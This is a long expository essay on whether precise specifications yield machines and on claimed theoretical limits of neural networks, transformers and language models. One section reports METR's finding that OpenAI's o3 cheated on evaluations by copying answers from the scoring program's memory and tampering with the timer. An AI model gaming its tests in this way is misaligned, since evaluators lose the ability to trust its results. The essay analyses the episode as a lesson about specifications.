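In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, about which jobs computers could take over. One of their examples was a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to take in other cars, traffic lights, pedestrians and perhaps a policeman, and judge which of them are a danger. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behavior. That March, the best entrant in a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert had covered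 just over 7 miles of a course of about 140.

A machine can learn part of this skill without a description of it. Suppose a program has recordings of experienced drivers and adjusts only one number, the shortest gap in traffic it will accept, which starts at 3 seconds. The program raises the number by a tenth of a second whenever a driver lets a gap pass that the program would have taken, and lowers it by a tenth whenever a driver takes a gap that the program would have refused. The number eventually settles near the drivers' own limit, perhaps 4.5 seconds, even if none of them could have named that figure.

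Neural networks learn in much the same way, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each example, the training program calculates which small change to each number would have brought the network's output closer to the right answer, then makes those changes. The programmers specify the adjustment method and supply the examples, but they do not describe the skill. The trained network is an exact set of instructions that a Turing machine could follow, though nobody wrote those instructions and people can understand very little of them.

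Machines have since learned to recognise faces, which was Polanyi's example. In 2014 researchers at Facebook trained a network to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. It was right 97.35 per cent of the time on a standard test, compared with 97.53 per cent for people. The researchers could not have written down how to recognise a face.

Cars can now also turn left without a human driver. By the end of 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with nobody at the wheel. In 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven by January 2025, the company's researchers found 96 per cent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than they would have expected from human drivers.

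These cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, a case much like Turing's faulty signal. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many arrived at once that cars stood blocking intersections and Waymo suspended the service.

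Dreyfus had warned about a related problem in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He accepted that neural networks can learn without rules, but pointed out that many different generalisations fit the same examples. He retold a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that had apparently learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead. Dreyfus thought that a network would generalise as people do only if it had a body and needs like theirs.

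The program that learned to accept gaps of 4.5 seconds has the same weakness. If every recording came from a dry road, it will accept the same gap on ice. Its designers can add examples of icy roads, and then of roads covered in wet leaves, but they will never think of everything. This is a real difficulty, though human drivers also misjudge ice. Landgrebe and Smith hold that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers do not have that reliability, and that the two should be compared by their total number of serious accidents.

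Evolution provides a more general objection to the idea that nobody can produce an intelligent system without a model of it. Natural selection produced human brains from much simpler organisms without a specification or mathematics. Turing compared teaching a machine to evolution, with changes to the machine corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be quicker, since someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. But nervous systems have been evolving for more than 500 million years, so evolution's success doesn't show that engineers can do the same at an affordable cost.

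### Limits with no exact statement

Levy and Murnane chose an example that people could check, since anyone in Phoenix can watch a car with an empty driver's seat turn left. A claim that machines will never have tacit knowledge, or never cope with truly new situations, is much harder to check. When a machine recognises faces, a follower of Polanyi can still say that it only matches patterns and does not know anyone.

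Landgrebe and Smith say clearly that their claim covers all computers, but they are less exact about the task. The machine must deal with the world at least as competently as people do. They don't list the situations it has to handle, and they can't, because a situation listed in advance is no longer new in their sense. They also don't say how many mistakes it may make. If a machine faced a thousand unfamiliar situations and failed in ten, its makers could say that people fail in some too, and Landgrebe and Smith could say that the other 990 resembled something in its training data.

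They do suggest repeatedly testing machines on fresh data of a kind absent from their training, and they predict that machines will fail. Failure would be useful evidence, but as they say of today's benchmarks, it would not prove that success is impossible. A proof would need a more definite task. Turing's proof relies on each case of the halting problem having one correct answer. Nobody has specified the correct response to every new situation, so nobody can derive a contradiction from the assumption that some machine gives it.

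## Does a precise description tell anyone how to build the thing?

Von Neumann promised a machine in return for a precise description. Some descriptions are almost machines already, while others are just as exact but give a builder nothing to start from. From most to least useful, they are:

| What the doubter supplies | Example | What a builder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A full procedure | The steps of insertion sort | Translate it into a program |
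| A finite table | The eight rows for "exactly two of three inputs are on" | Wire up a network, if the table is small enough |
| A checker | A program that tests whether a Sudoku grid is correct | Search for an answer that passes |
| A logical relation between inputs and outputs | "Every request eventually gets a grant" | Sometimes calculate a machine, or prove that there is none |
| A definition that no machine can compute | The list of programs that never stop | Build something that is right in some cases |

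A description that gives a full procedure is easy to implement, because compilers automatically turn procedures into running programs. McCulloch and Pitts settled the case of finite tables. People disagree about the value of a precise description when it states what counts as success but not how to achieve it.

### Searching with a checker

A checker doesn't show how to find an answer, but one method, universal search, works for every task that has a checker and an answer. The mathematician Leonid Levin published it in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces the idea with two algorithms when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed and stopping at the first answer takes at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. Universal search applies the same idea to every possible program.

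The search cannot give every program an equal share of its time, because there are infinitely many programs. It gives a program l bits long a share of 2⁻ˡ. These shares add up to at most 1 if the programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. Most programs print nonsense or nothing. Whenever a program prints something, the search runs the checker on it and stops if the answer is right.

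An ordinary computer can do this in rounds, as in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). In a round with a budget of 1,024 steps, each 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and each 10-bit program for one. If no answer passes, the budget doubles for the next round.

Suppose that some program of l bits finds a correct answer, and that running it and checking its answer takes t steps. The search runs this program for one step in every 2ˡ, so it finds a correct answer within about 2ˡ × t steps, or sooner if another program succeeds first.

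Suppose a program needs a million steps and the computer does a billion steps a second. If the program is 40 bits long, 2ˡ is about 10¹² and the search takes up to 35 years, or just over a day on ten thousand computers. If it is 1,000 bits long, which is only 125 characters or about two lines of program text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹ and no feasible number of computers would be enough.

The factor 2ˡ is the same however large the input is. So if any fast procedure exists for solving Sudoku puzzles of every size, universal search is also fast, even if nobody has discovered that procedure. "Fast" here refers to how running time grows with the size of the puzzle, which is what theorists usually care about. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) extends this with a program that needs no quick way to check answers. The program searches all possible proofs for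 ones showing that some program always computes the specified function within a certain time, and it spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. For large inputs, it typically takes at most about five times as long as the best program covered by such a proof.

One of Hutter's examples was matrix multiplication, for which the best known exponent was then about 2.38. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026. Since that method comes with a proof, Hutter's program had in effect achieved the same exponent 24 years earlier. But nobody could have learned the method from the program, because it first has to find the proof. Finding even a 1,000-bit proof would take more than 10³⁰¹ steps, and a real proof of this kind is far longer.

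Turing's theorem still applies to universal search, because no checker can confirm in every case that a program runs forever. The search also never ends if the task has no correct answer. Within those limits, von Neumann was right in principle, because universal search combined with a checker for a solvable task is a machine that solves it. The obstacle is the time the search takes, which a precise description does not reduce.

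### Building a machine from a logical requirement

Many useful machines, such as lift controllers and communication circuits, keep receiving inputs and responding to them without ever finishing, so nobody can check their complete output. In 1957 Church asked whether a procedure could take a logical statement of how such a machine's outputs should relate to its inputs, and either build the machine or report that none exists. This question is now called Church's synthesis problem.

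Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. Each client can send a request at any time. The specification has two requirements:

- The arbiter never gives both clients a grant at the same moment.
- Every request eventually gets a grant, at that moment or later.

J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 for specifications in a logic that can refer to moments in time and to sets of moments. They treated the task as a game between the machine and an opponent. In each round, the opponent chooses an input and the machine chooses an output. The game goes on forever, and the machine wins if the whole sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification.

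The game is infinite, but it can be analysed because only a limited amount of the past matters. With a single client, the machine only needs to track whether a request is waiting. The game therefore has finitely many positions, and the machine wins if it keeps returning to the one in which nothing is waiting.

In the simplest games, the machine only has to reach a winning position once. A computer can solve these by working backwards. It starts with the set of winning positions, then adds every position from which the machine has an output that leads into the set whatever the opponent does. It repeats this until no more positions can be added. If the set then contains the starting position, the machine can win, and the outputs found along the way are its instructions. Games that go on forever take more work, but Büchi and Landweber proved that a procedure can always determine who wins, and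 that if the machine can win, it can do so with a finite memory.

Sometimes the opponent wins even though the specification contains no contradiction. Suppose a machine receives a 0 or a 1 each day and also prints one, and today's output must equal tomorrow's input. Every sequence of inputs has a sequence of outputs that satisfies this. If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, the outputs should be 1, 1, 0 and so on. But no machine can be sure of printing them, because an opponent who sees today's output can supply the opposite tomorrow. Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia, in *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, use nearly the same example to show that having a correct output for every input sequence is not enough, because the machine must choose each output before the rest of the sequence arrives.

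This limit does not depend on computing power. Neither a person nor a device that solved the halting problem could meet the specification. Anyone could meet it if it allowed a day's wait before answering.

The Büchi–Landweber procedure is extremely slow in the worst case. Computer scientists later turned to temporal logic, a simpler language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that for a specification of length n in this language, the problem takes doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This expression equals 65,536 when n is 4, and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10.

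Vardi points out in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* that a good engineer would do no better than the automatic method in the worst case, because for some specifications even the smallest correct machine has doubly exponentially many states. Many specifications are easier. Engineers have used synthesis tools to produce an arbiter for a standard on-chip communication bus and a driver for an Intel network controller, partly by restricting the specification language.

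The difficulty is greater when the machine has several parts that don't all see the same inputs. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved that no procedure can determine in general whether such a machine can meet a given specification, even if it has only two independent parts.

The proof uses a specification that forces the two parts to print the computation of a Turing machine, one stage at a time. Each part receives signals that the other can't detect, and must print the next stage at each signal. The two printouts must agree when both parts have had the same number of signals, and be one stage apart when one part has had one signal more. Since neither part can detect how many signals the other has had, both can be sure of meeting these requirements only by printing the real computation. If the specification also requires the computation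 to end, a suitable pair of parts exists exactly when the Turing machine stops. A procedure that could always determine whether the parts exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

A builder can check all pairs of small circuits against the specification, one pair at a time. This search will find a working pair if one exists. If none exists, the builder may never find out, however precise the specification is.

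### A perfect agent that nobody can build

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter also precisely defined an ideal intelligent agent, called AIXI. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, then acts again. It doesn't know which world it is in, so it considers every world that a program could simulate. It gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, drops those that conflict with what it has seen, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

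AIXI's way of learning comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s. If a machine runs programs made of random bits, the probability that its output begins with a given string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where l is the length of p. After seeing 01010101, this method strongly expects 0 next, because a very short program can print 01 over and over, while a program that prints the same eight digits and then breaks the pattern usually has to be longer.

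No machine can compute M exactly, because a program that has printed nothing so far might print x after another trillion steps or might run forever. Someone who runs all the programs side by side can add each one to the total when it prints x. The total then rises towards the right value, but no general method can tell how close it is.

AIXI is harder still. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether a machine could give a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one. They thought that any useful ideal of a perfect agent must allow this. Standard AIXI does not, partly because two actions may be exactly equally good, and no such series can reliably detect a tie. Leike and Hutter showed that the problem goes away if the agent may choose an action that is very nearly the best and if long-term value is defined slightly differently. Even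 then, nobody could tell when the answers had settled.

For any fixed lifetime, a finite table can list AIXI's behaviour, so some machine behaves exactly as AIXI would for that long. But no general procedure can produce these tables, just as none can solve the halting problem.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this weakens the theory as a foundation for artificial intelligence, since nobody can build a system that uses it. Solomonoff regarded his method as a "gold standard" for comparing methods that people can use. Hutter described a restricted version of AIXI that outperforms any other agent limited to l bits and t steps, but it needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. The factor of 2ˡ, which also appears in universal search, makes it impractical.

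AIXI is a precise description that no machine can satisfy. People do not satisfy it either, since they do not consider every computable world before they act.

### Training against a checker

Universal search is slow because it starts from scratch, giving each program a share of time that depends only on its length. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that can divide the time according to any set of probabilities. If experience suggests that a program has a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one, it gets a millionth of the time. The search then takes about a million times as long as the program itself, which is slow but feasible, even if the program is 1,000 bits long.

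*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) includes a theorem that each bit of information that past data contain about the solution can at most double the speed of the search. If a solution takes 1,000 bits to write down and the data supply 960 of them, the search's slowdown factor can fall from 10³⁰¹ to about 10¹². On this view, a checkable task can be solved without learning, but solving it in a reasonable time requires learning.

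Modern AI training combines learned guesses with a checker in much this way, though without a guarantee of finding the best program. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, which makes its attempts at a problem much better than random. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then makes many attempts at mathematics or programming problems. A checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes, called this the major new stage of training in 2025.

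Training with a checker works only if the model already solves the problem often enough for some attempts to pass. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a batch of 64 has a 47 per cent chance of including a success that training can reinforce. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, the checker will almost certainly reject the whole batch, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed.

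In his short essay *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argued that training of this kind has changed which tasks machines can take over. In the 1980s, a task had to be simple enough for a programmer to write out the steps. Now a machine only needs to be able to practise the task, by starting again after each attempt, making many attempts, and having each one scored automatically. This is close to von Neumann's view, but it requires less of the doubter, who only has to supply a way of recognising success.

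Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, made a stronger claim in July 2025. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei listed five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
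- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, and not only marked right or wrong.

One example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can score any arrangement immediately, and a slightly better arrangement gets a slightly better score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score well, has improved the best known answers to problems like this.

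Wei's law applies only to tasks that are "solvable". Anyone can check two proposed factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it was, so a machine cannot gradually improve its guesses. We cannot use the law to determine in advance whether such a task has a fast solution.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have set for it, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also observed that hard-to-verify benchmarks have trouble becoming popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Results from 2026 fit the law, such as the proofs about the permanent polynomial, which a computer could check line by line. They do not show how much AI improved over the same period at giving career advice, for example. Anyone measuring that would need a reliable way to score the advice, and could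 then use the scores for training.

Companies' choices also make the comparison harder. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports a 2026 talk in which Karpathy cited the improvement in chess between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example of how ability depends on what companies put into training. Companies' attention to mathematics and programming may explain some of the faster progress in those fields. By Dubach's account, Karpathy now thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which this happens.

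That is a prediction, but a missing checker need not be a permanent barrier, because people can often make a task easier to check. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has worked out the answer, and that a set of test cases can replace a tedious reading of a program. Other checks are slow whether a human or a machine proposed the idea. For example, it would take years to find out whether a new diet is healthy.

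### Passing the test without the ability

A more serious objection to training against a checker is that a machine may pass the test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The arbiter shows that this can happen even when the specification is simple and exact. Finkbeiner gives a five-state circuit that keeps track of requests and answers each one. A two-state circuit also meets the specification. It ignores the requests and gives each client a grant in turn, forever, so both clients always get a grant eventually and never at the same time.

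A search for small machines would find the two-state circuit first. Universal search also favors small solutions, because it gives shorter programs more time. If a trick is simpler than the real skill, a method that looks for the simplest way to pass will tend to find the trick.

This has happened with AI systems. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported tests of OpenAI's model o3. One task was to write a fast program for a certain calculation. In one attempt, o3 wrote a program that copied the correct answer from the memory of the scoring program, which had already calculated it. It also interfered with the timer. METR found this kind of cheating in about 30 per cent of attempts at a set of AI research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked. The figure was under 1 per cent in a larger set of software tasks, where the model usually could not see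 the scoring code.

Von Neumann could reply that the machine did exactly what the test required, and that anyone who wanted something else should have described it. This is a fair answer for the arbiter. An engineer can add a requirement that no client gets a grant without a request, which rules out the two-state circuit. "Eventually" still allows a delay of a year, so the engineer may also add a time limit. After a few such changes, the specification probably matches what the engineer wanted.

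The list is much harder to finish for a task such as writing good software, where each new test may have its own loophole. Someone who says that machines cannot write good software may then reject one machine after another that passes the tests, sometimes with good reason. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem. If a computer has checked a proof in Lean and the theorem is stated correctly, the proof is valid whether the machine that wrote it understood mathematics or found a trick.

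## Does a theorem about one design bind the designs that follow it?

Many papers announce a fundamental limit of neural networks, language models or AI agents. Most prove it for one class of system, and engineers can build another, just as counting sort avoids the permanent bound on comparison sorting. Each theorem specifies the machines, the task, the resources and the error allowed. A later design may escape the limit by changing any of these, although some changes don't affect the proof.

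### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns from examples. In its simplest form it is a single threshold unit like those of McCulloch and Pitts, except that each input has an adjustable weight, which may be negative. The unit adds the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs 1 if the total is at least its threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise.

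Exclusive-or is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a unit with weights a and b could do it. Each possible input then gives an inequality:

- With neither input on, the output is 0, so 0 < θ.
- With only the first on, the output is 1, so a ≥ θ.
- With only the second on, the output is 1, so b ≥ θ.
- With both on, the output is 0, so a + b < θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives a + b ≥ 2θ. Because θ is greater than 0, 2θ is greater than θ, so a + b is greater than θ, which contradicts the last inequality. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so no amount of training can find them.

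This limit applies to a single unit. Three units connected by McCulloch and Pitts's method of 1943 can compute exclusive-or.

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied a machine with any number of detectors, each of which examines a set of points in a picture and can compute anything about them. One threshold unit then weighs the detectors' outputs. They proved that if such a machine can tell whether the number of "on" points is odd, at least one detector must examine the whole picture.

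To see why, suppose the picture has n points and each detector examines at most m of them. Shuffling the points does not change how many are on, so averaging the machine's total over all shufflings still gives the right answers. The averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most m in k, the number of points that are on. It must be below the threshold for k = 0, at or above it for k = 1, below it again for k = 2, and so on up to k = n, so it crosses the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree m can cross a given level at most m times, so m is at least n.

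Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that finding out whether they were right was an important problem. Their doubt was about learning. Rosenblatt's rule was certain to find suitable weights for a single unit if any existed, but nobody had such a rule for units in the middle of a network, where an error in the final output does not show which unit caused it.

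Many researchers left the field in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how far the book was responsible. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. This method replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the output slightly. It then works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed. Their networks learned exclusive-or, and developers still train language models this way. The guess about layered networks was wrong, although the theorems of 1969 remain true.

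### Transformers that answer at once

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to update every list with information from the others. Designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer text adds more lists to update in parallel but does not add layers.

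Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers at once can do only tasks in the class TC⁰. These are the tasks that circuits of threshold gates can do with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that stays below some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and checks whether the count reaches a threshold. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers grows only like log n for an input of n tokens, and it does not cover a model that reads its own output.

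Tracking a ball under shuffled cups probably lies outside TC⁰. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. Given a list of swaps, such as "cups 2 and 5", the model must output the ball's final position. A person can follow the ball with one finger, but each position depends on the one before, and a circuit with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of successive steps.

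The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, and these may have to be very long. A network can work out the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, instead of following the ball through every swap in turn. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps. If each round took four layers, GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers, would have had enough layers to handle a list hundreds of times longer than it could read.

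There is also no proof that the cup task is outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that TC⁰ might contain every task that a Turing machine can do in polynomial time, though few experts expect it. Even for threshold circuits with only two layers, proving a lower bound above every fixed power of n is a major open problem, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). Such a proof has to rule out every possible set of weights. Similarly, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient algorithm.

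The permanent polynomial is an exception. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC⁰ circuits cannot compute it if a single simple rule generates the circuits for every input length. Researchers later showed that transformers meet this condition. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps will therefore fail to compute the permanent polynomial of some tables, whatever its weights.

### Writing intermediate steps

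Chatbots usually write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering a difficult question. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. In the cup task, a model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each step then depends only on the previous position and the next swap, so even a model with few layers can compute it easily.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add, and others have since tightened some of the results:

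| Steps written for an input of n tokens | Tasks that transformers can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only tasks in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every task that takes a Turing machine time proportional to n, and none that needs much more than n² |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the tasks that a Turing machine can do in polynomial time |
| Any number | Every task that a Turing machine can do |

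In the proofs, a transformer imitates a Turing machine. At each step, it writes the machine's state, the symbol the machine prints and the direction its head moves. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then reads what the machine printed when the head was last there.

Some of these results use a simplified form of attention, and they show only that suitable weights exist, which training might not find. In experiments reported in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), small transformers did learn three step-by-step tasks of this kind when they could write intermediate steps, and failed without them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps will often require too much computation to be practical.

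Some steps can take place outside the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) analyses a program that searches for a route through a network of one-way roads. The program keeps a list of places to visit and asks a model only whether a road leads directly from one place to another. Each question requires only a simple lookup, but together the program and the model can determine whether a route exists. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer that answers immediately can do this for networks of every size.

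Gai and colleagues also tested a program that called a small language model 85 times for each competition mathematics problem and combined its attempts. The program solved 43.6 per cent of the problems. When they trained the same model on transcripts of this process to work alone, its score levelled off at about 36 per cent. A model with more than twice as many parameters closed the gap.

External memory removes another restriction. A real model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, so by itself it is a finite machine. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected an existing Google model to a memory that it could read and write, and showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine without changing the model's weights. But a Turing machine can also simulate the combination, so the combination still can't solve the halting problem.

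### False statements

Language models sometimes present falsehoods as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid this entirely. Their proof, a diagonal argument, starts with a list of all possible questions and any list of models that a program can generate. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 1's or model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

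In the proof, the correct answers depend on what the listed models answer, unlike a fact such as the capital of France. Some machine outside the list gets all these questions right, because the definition of the correct answers is also a procedure for finding them.

The theorem also uses a standard that allows no errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the diagonal argument but shows that, with enough good training data, false answers can become extremely rare. The two results are compatible because a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions, all of them too long for anyone to type.

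*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) examines how a model combines what its parts have learned. When the parts compete over a fact that they all hold, no way of combining their knowledge can at once report it truthfully, avoid creating extra confidence, use every relevant part, and give the best answer that the knowledge supports.

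A transformer can gain extra confidence when it adds the scores of its parts. Suppose two parts each favour the same next token over its only rival with a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, giving 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. That may be exactly right if the parts have independent evidence, but it is too high if they rely on the same evidence. Karpowicz notes that the extra confidence doesn't make an answer false, and that the theorems do not show that failure is inevitable for every model or every question.

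In one of Karpowicz's examples, a user asks how some trade talks ended, and the only information the model has is that they took place. It can answer that the talks took place and that it has no information about the outcome. This answer is truthful and uses the available information, though the user may find it unsatisfying.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. A calculator joined to a database of correct answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. The paper also explains why models make some mistakes after learning to imitate text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about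 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 per cent sure. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's theorem counts "I don't know" as an error whenever its definition requires another answer, so a model that declines is doing a different task and does not refute the theorem. Declining also has a drawback, because a model that always declines avoids wrong answers but is useless.

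### Agents and difficult tasks

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models cannot carry out or check tasks above a certain level of difficulty. They extend the claim to AI agents, programs that use language models to take actions such as booking travel. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so an input of N tokens takes about N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers represent each token. (Proofs that attention cannot be computed much faster assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).) The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some tasks take more operations than this N² × d. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than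 N.

A single pass through a model can't do more operations than it contains, so the argument holds for an answer of one token. But a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of k tokens from a given set. The list is exponentially long, but the model makes another pass for every token it writes, so the only obstacle is the list's length, as it would be for a person. They also include the question of how many such strings there are, which can be answered without listing them. With a set of two tokens and strings of length 10, the answer is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

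Another example is multiplying two n by n matrices with the school method, which takes n³ multiplications. The prompt must contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. That is more than n³, so by Sikka and Sikka's own count even one pass contains enough operations.

They also argue that one agent cannot reliably check another's work, because checking is often harder than the task itself. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, their agent would compare it with all roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. But anyone who can find the shortest route can check a proposed one by comparing the two lengths. A method from 1962 finds the shortest route through n cities in about n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities. An agent could write a program that uses this method, and the program would run in seconds.

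Sikka and Sikka doubt that models trained to write long chains of thought escape the limit, but they offer this as an intuition. One of their reasons is that each step still performs the same limited amount of computation. That reason is not enough, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that many such steps can add up to any computation that takes polynomial time. Sikka and Sikka's other reason is that models have far too few tokens for many tasks. This is often true, but developers can raise the number of tokens. For tasks that take exponential time, no realistic amount of computation will be enough on any machine. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model.

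### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claimed a much broader limit, which covers every method of learning from data. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of how people behave in different situations and use any method to learn from them. Dr Ingenia only has to produce a program of limited size that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. They argued that no method can do this in polynomial time, assuming that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly, even by procedures that use random choices.

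The proof has five steps:

1. Consider a source of examples that is one of two kinds. Either some short program always predicts the behaviour from the situation, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
2. By an earlier theorem, finding out which kind it is is at least as hard as every task whose solutions are quick to check.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. Run it on the source, then test the resulting program on fresh examples.
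4. If a perfect short program exists, the method has to produce one that beats chance, and the test will show this. If no short program beats chance, the method's program will fail the test.
5. The method therefore quickly does a task that, by assumption, has no fast procedure, so there is no such method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objected that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof needs a learning method that works for every source described in the first step, including sources constructed to encode hard puzzles. Human behaviour is one particular source, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones.

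The proof uses no facts about people. If the situations are photographs and the behaviour is naming the person in them, the same five steps would prove that face recognition cannot be learned, yet networks have learned it. The theorem shows that every fast learner fails on some source, but this does not imply that every fast learner fails on human behaviour.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that learning it is hard. They would also have to account for the fact that any particular learning system picks up some patterns more easily than others, and those may be the patterns in human behaviour.

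Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, a performance measure and a resource budget. These correspond closely to the four parts of a limit. The phrase "human-level" specifies none of these, because people differ greatly and are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. If Majumdar is right, the claim that machines will never have general intelligence is as indefinite as the claim that they soon will.

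Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. This matters most for systems that barely qualify. If the standard allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails 4.9 per cent, replacing 0.2 per cent of the tasks with ones it fails can disqualify it. A system that fails 1 per cent would still qualify after a change of that size.

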